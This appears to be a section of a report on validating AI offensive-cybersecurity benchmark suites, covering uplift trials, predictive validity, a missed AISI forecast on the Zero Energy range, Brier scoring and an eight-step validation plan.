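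Existing evidence conflicts on who benefits most from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) describes a Hack The Box contest with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI and less skilled teams had weaker results, the opposite of RAND's pattern. The contest teams apparently chose whether to use AI, so those with and without it may have differed in other ways, whereas RAND assigned AI at random. But RAND's difference between groups could easily be due to chance, so neither result settles the question.

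*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) suggests an explanation for the contest result. Under time pressure, many teams that had planned to work alongside an AI assistant handed it whole tasks instead. Experts gave it detailed technical instructions, while novices gave it poor ones and often just repeated the request, hoping for a better answer. Some beginners did use the assistant to learn. This advantage for experts may shrink as agents need less instruction, and evaluators would have to repeat the human trial to detect the change.

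Such trials are slow. RAND's participants finished in January 2026 and the results appeared in May. By then, the 2025 chatbots were a poor guide to what attackers could use. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of these studies. The solutions they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks and versioned testing software, which would both make it easier to repeat a trial with a newer model.

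### Prediction: do scores forecast anything outside the suite?

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict performance elsewhere. For a security suite, the outcome might be success on a range that the designers kept out of the suite, progress in an exercise against a real organisation that has agreed to take part, or the number of flaws that software makers confirm. The testers must record their predictions before seeing the outcome, and those predictions should be more accurate than a simpler method's. If the suite's predictions for a new range were wrong by 14 percentage points on average, and predictions from release dates alone were wrong by 15, the suite would have added almost nothing.

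Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* illustrates how hard it is to generalise from purpose-built targets to real ones. In a suite of attacks across several systems, K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing. But K3 had no verified solutions on FrontierCyber's real products, so success in the first suite was evidently not enough for success in the second. Since GLM-5.2 also scored zero on FrontierCyber, those results can't establish whether K3's lead in the first suite reflects any advantage against real targets. A useful outcome for that comparison must be one that only some of the models achieve.

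### Failed forecasts as evidence

AISI forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, but one did the first time the range was used. Engadget quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The wrong forecast is evidence about how AISI interprets its own tests, and at least three explanations would fit.

The router mistake and the disabled protections may have made the network easier than its designers thought. If so, the models should do much worse on the corrected version. Alternatively, AISI may have underestimated how quickly models would improve. Or it may have known roughly how strong the models would be but misjudged how well they would do on a network with no planted route.

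Splitting the forecast would show whether the error came from relying on the older tests or from guessing the models' future scores. AISI could give independent forecasters who don't know the result the Astra models' actual scores on its older tests, and ask whether those models would solve Zero Energy. If the forecasters still said no, that would count heavily against the older tests' ability to predict performance on open-ended attacks. If they said yes, the tests were informative and the error came from guessing the scores.

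Underestimating progress is probably part of the answer, since new models had already outpaced both of AISI's estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks, eight months and 4.7 months. At those rates, the length of task that models could handle would have grown by about 54% or 109% during the five months that Zero Energy took to build. A range designed to be slightly too hard for today's models could therefore be out of date by the time it opens. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI now says there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow down.

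Forecasts are more useful with probabilities attached. They can then be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If Zero Energy fell in 2026, a forecast that gave this a 40% chance would score 0.36, and one that gave it 5% would score 0.90. One event can't show who is the better forecaster, but a few dozen predictions about new tasks could. Repeated errors in the same direction would also be more worrying than errors in both directions.

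### A validation plan

The steps below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Testers should set the exact pass marks before each study, because almost any result can look encouraging afterwards.

| Step | What the testers do | What would count against the suite |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasts | State each claim, and give a probability for each model's result before the run | Forecasts based on the suite are no better than guesses from release dates, or keep missing in the same direction |
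| 2. Content | Ask practitioners to match unlabelled tasks to ATT&CK techniques and NICE roles | Practitioners don't recognise the tasks, or common techniques have no task |
| 3. Process | Have two people independently classify stored transcripts | Many successes avoid the skill that the task is supposed to test |
| 4. Structure | Run the suite on about 30 varied models and correct for general ability | Tests of the same layer agree no better than tests of different layers |
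| 5. Held-out range | Predict each model's success rate on a network outside the suite | The predictions are no better than ones from a general ability score |
| 6. Known groups | Compare 20 experts with 20 novices, and attackers with defenders | Experts have no clear lead, or the same specialists lead on everything |
| 7. Uplift trial | Assign people at random to work alone, with a chatbot or with an agent | Models with higher scores give people no more help |
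| 8. Real systems | Run a supervised exercise against a consenting organisation's security team, and have makers confirm any flaws found | Higher-scoring models get no further and find no more real flaws |

The first three steps need little beyond staff time and runs the testers already have. Step 5 is cheap if a suitable range exists. Ten runs for each of seven models would cost about $11,800 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per run on Zero Energy. Building a new range could add several months of work.

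The uplift trial may also need fewer participants than RAND's experience suggests. Detecting an 18-point effect takes more than a hundred people in each arm, but if agents raise novices' success rate from 5% to 85%, ten in each arm would almost certainly be enough. Detecting smaller effects, such as the difference between two strong agents, would still take the larger trial.

A suite that fails one step can still be useful. If testers found no separate layers at step 4, they could drop the layer scores and still use the total to forecast success on new networks. If step 7 failed, the suite could still support claims about agents acting alone, but a government could no longer cite it as evidence of how much a model would help a novice. Step 8 has to cover both attack and defence, because a defensive score needs its own test against a real intrusion exercise. For the manufacturer, that would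 mean having the AI defender work with its security team while hired attackers try to reach the designs, and comparing the results with exercises in which the team worked alone.
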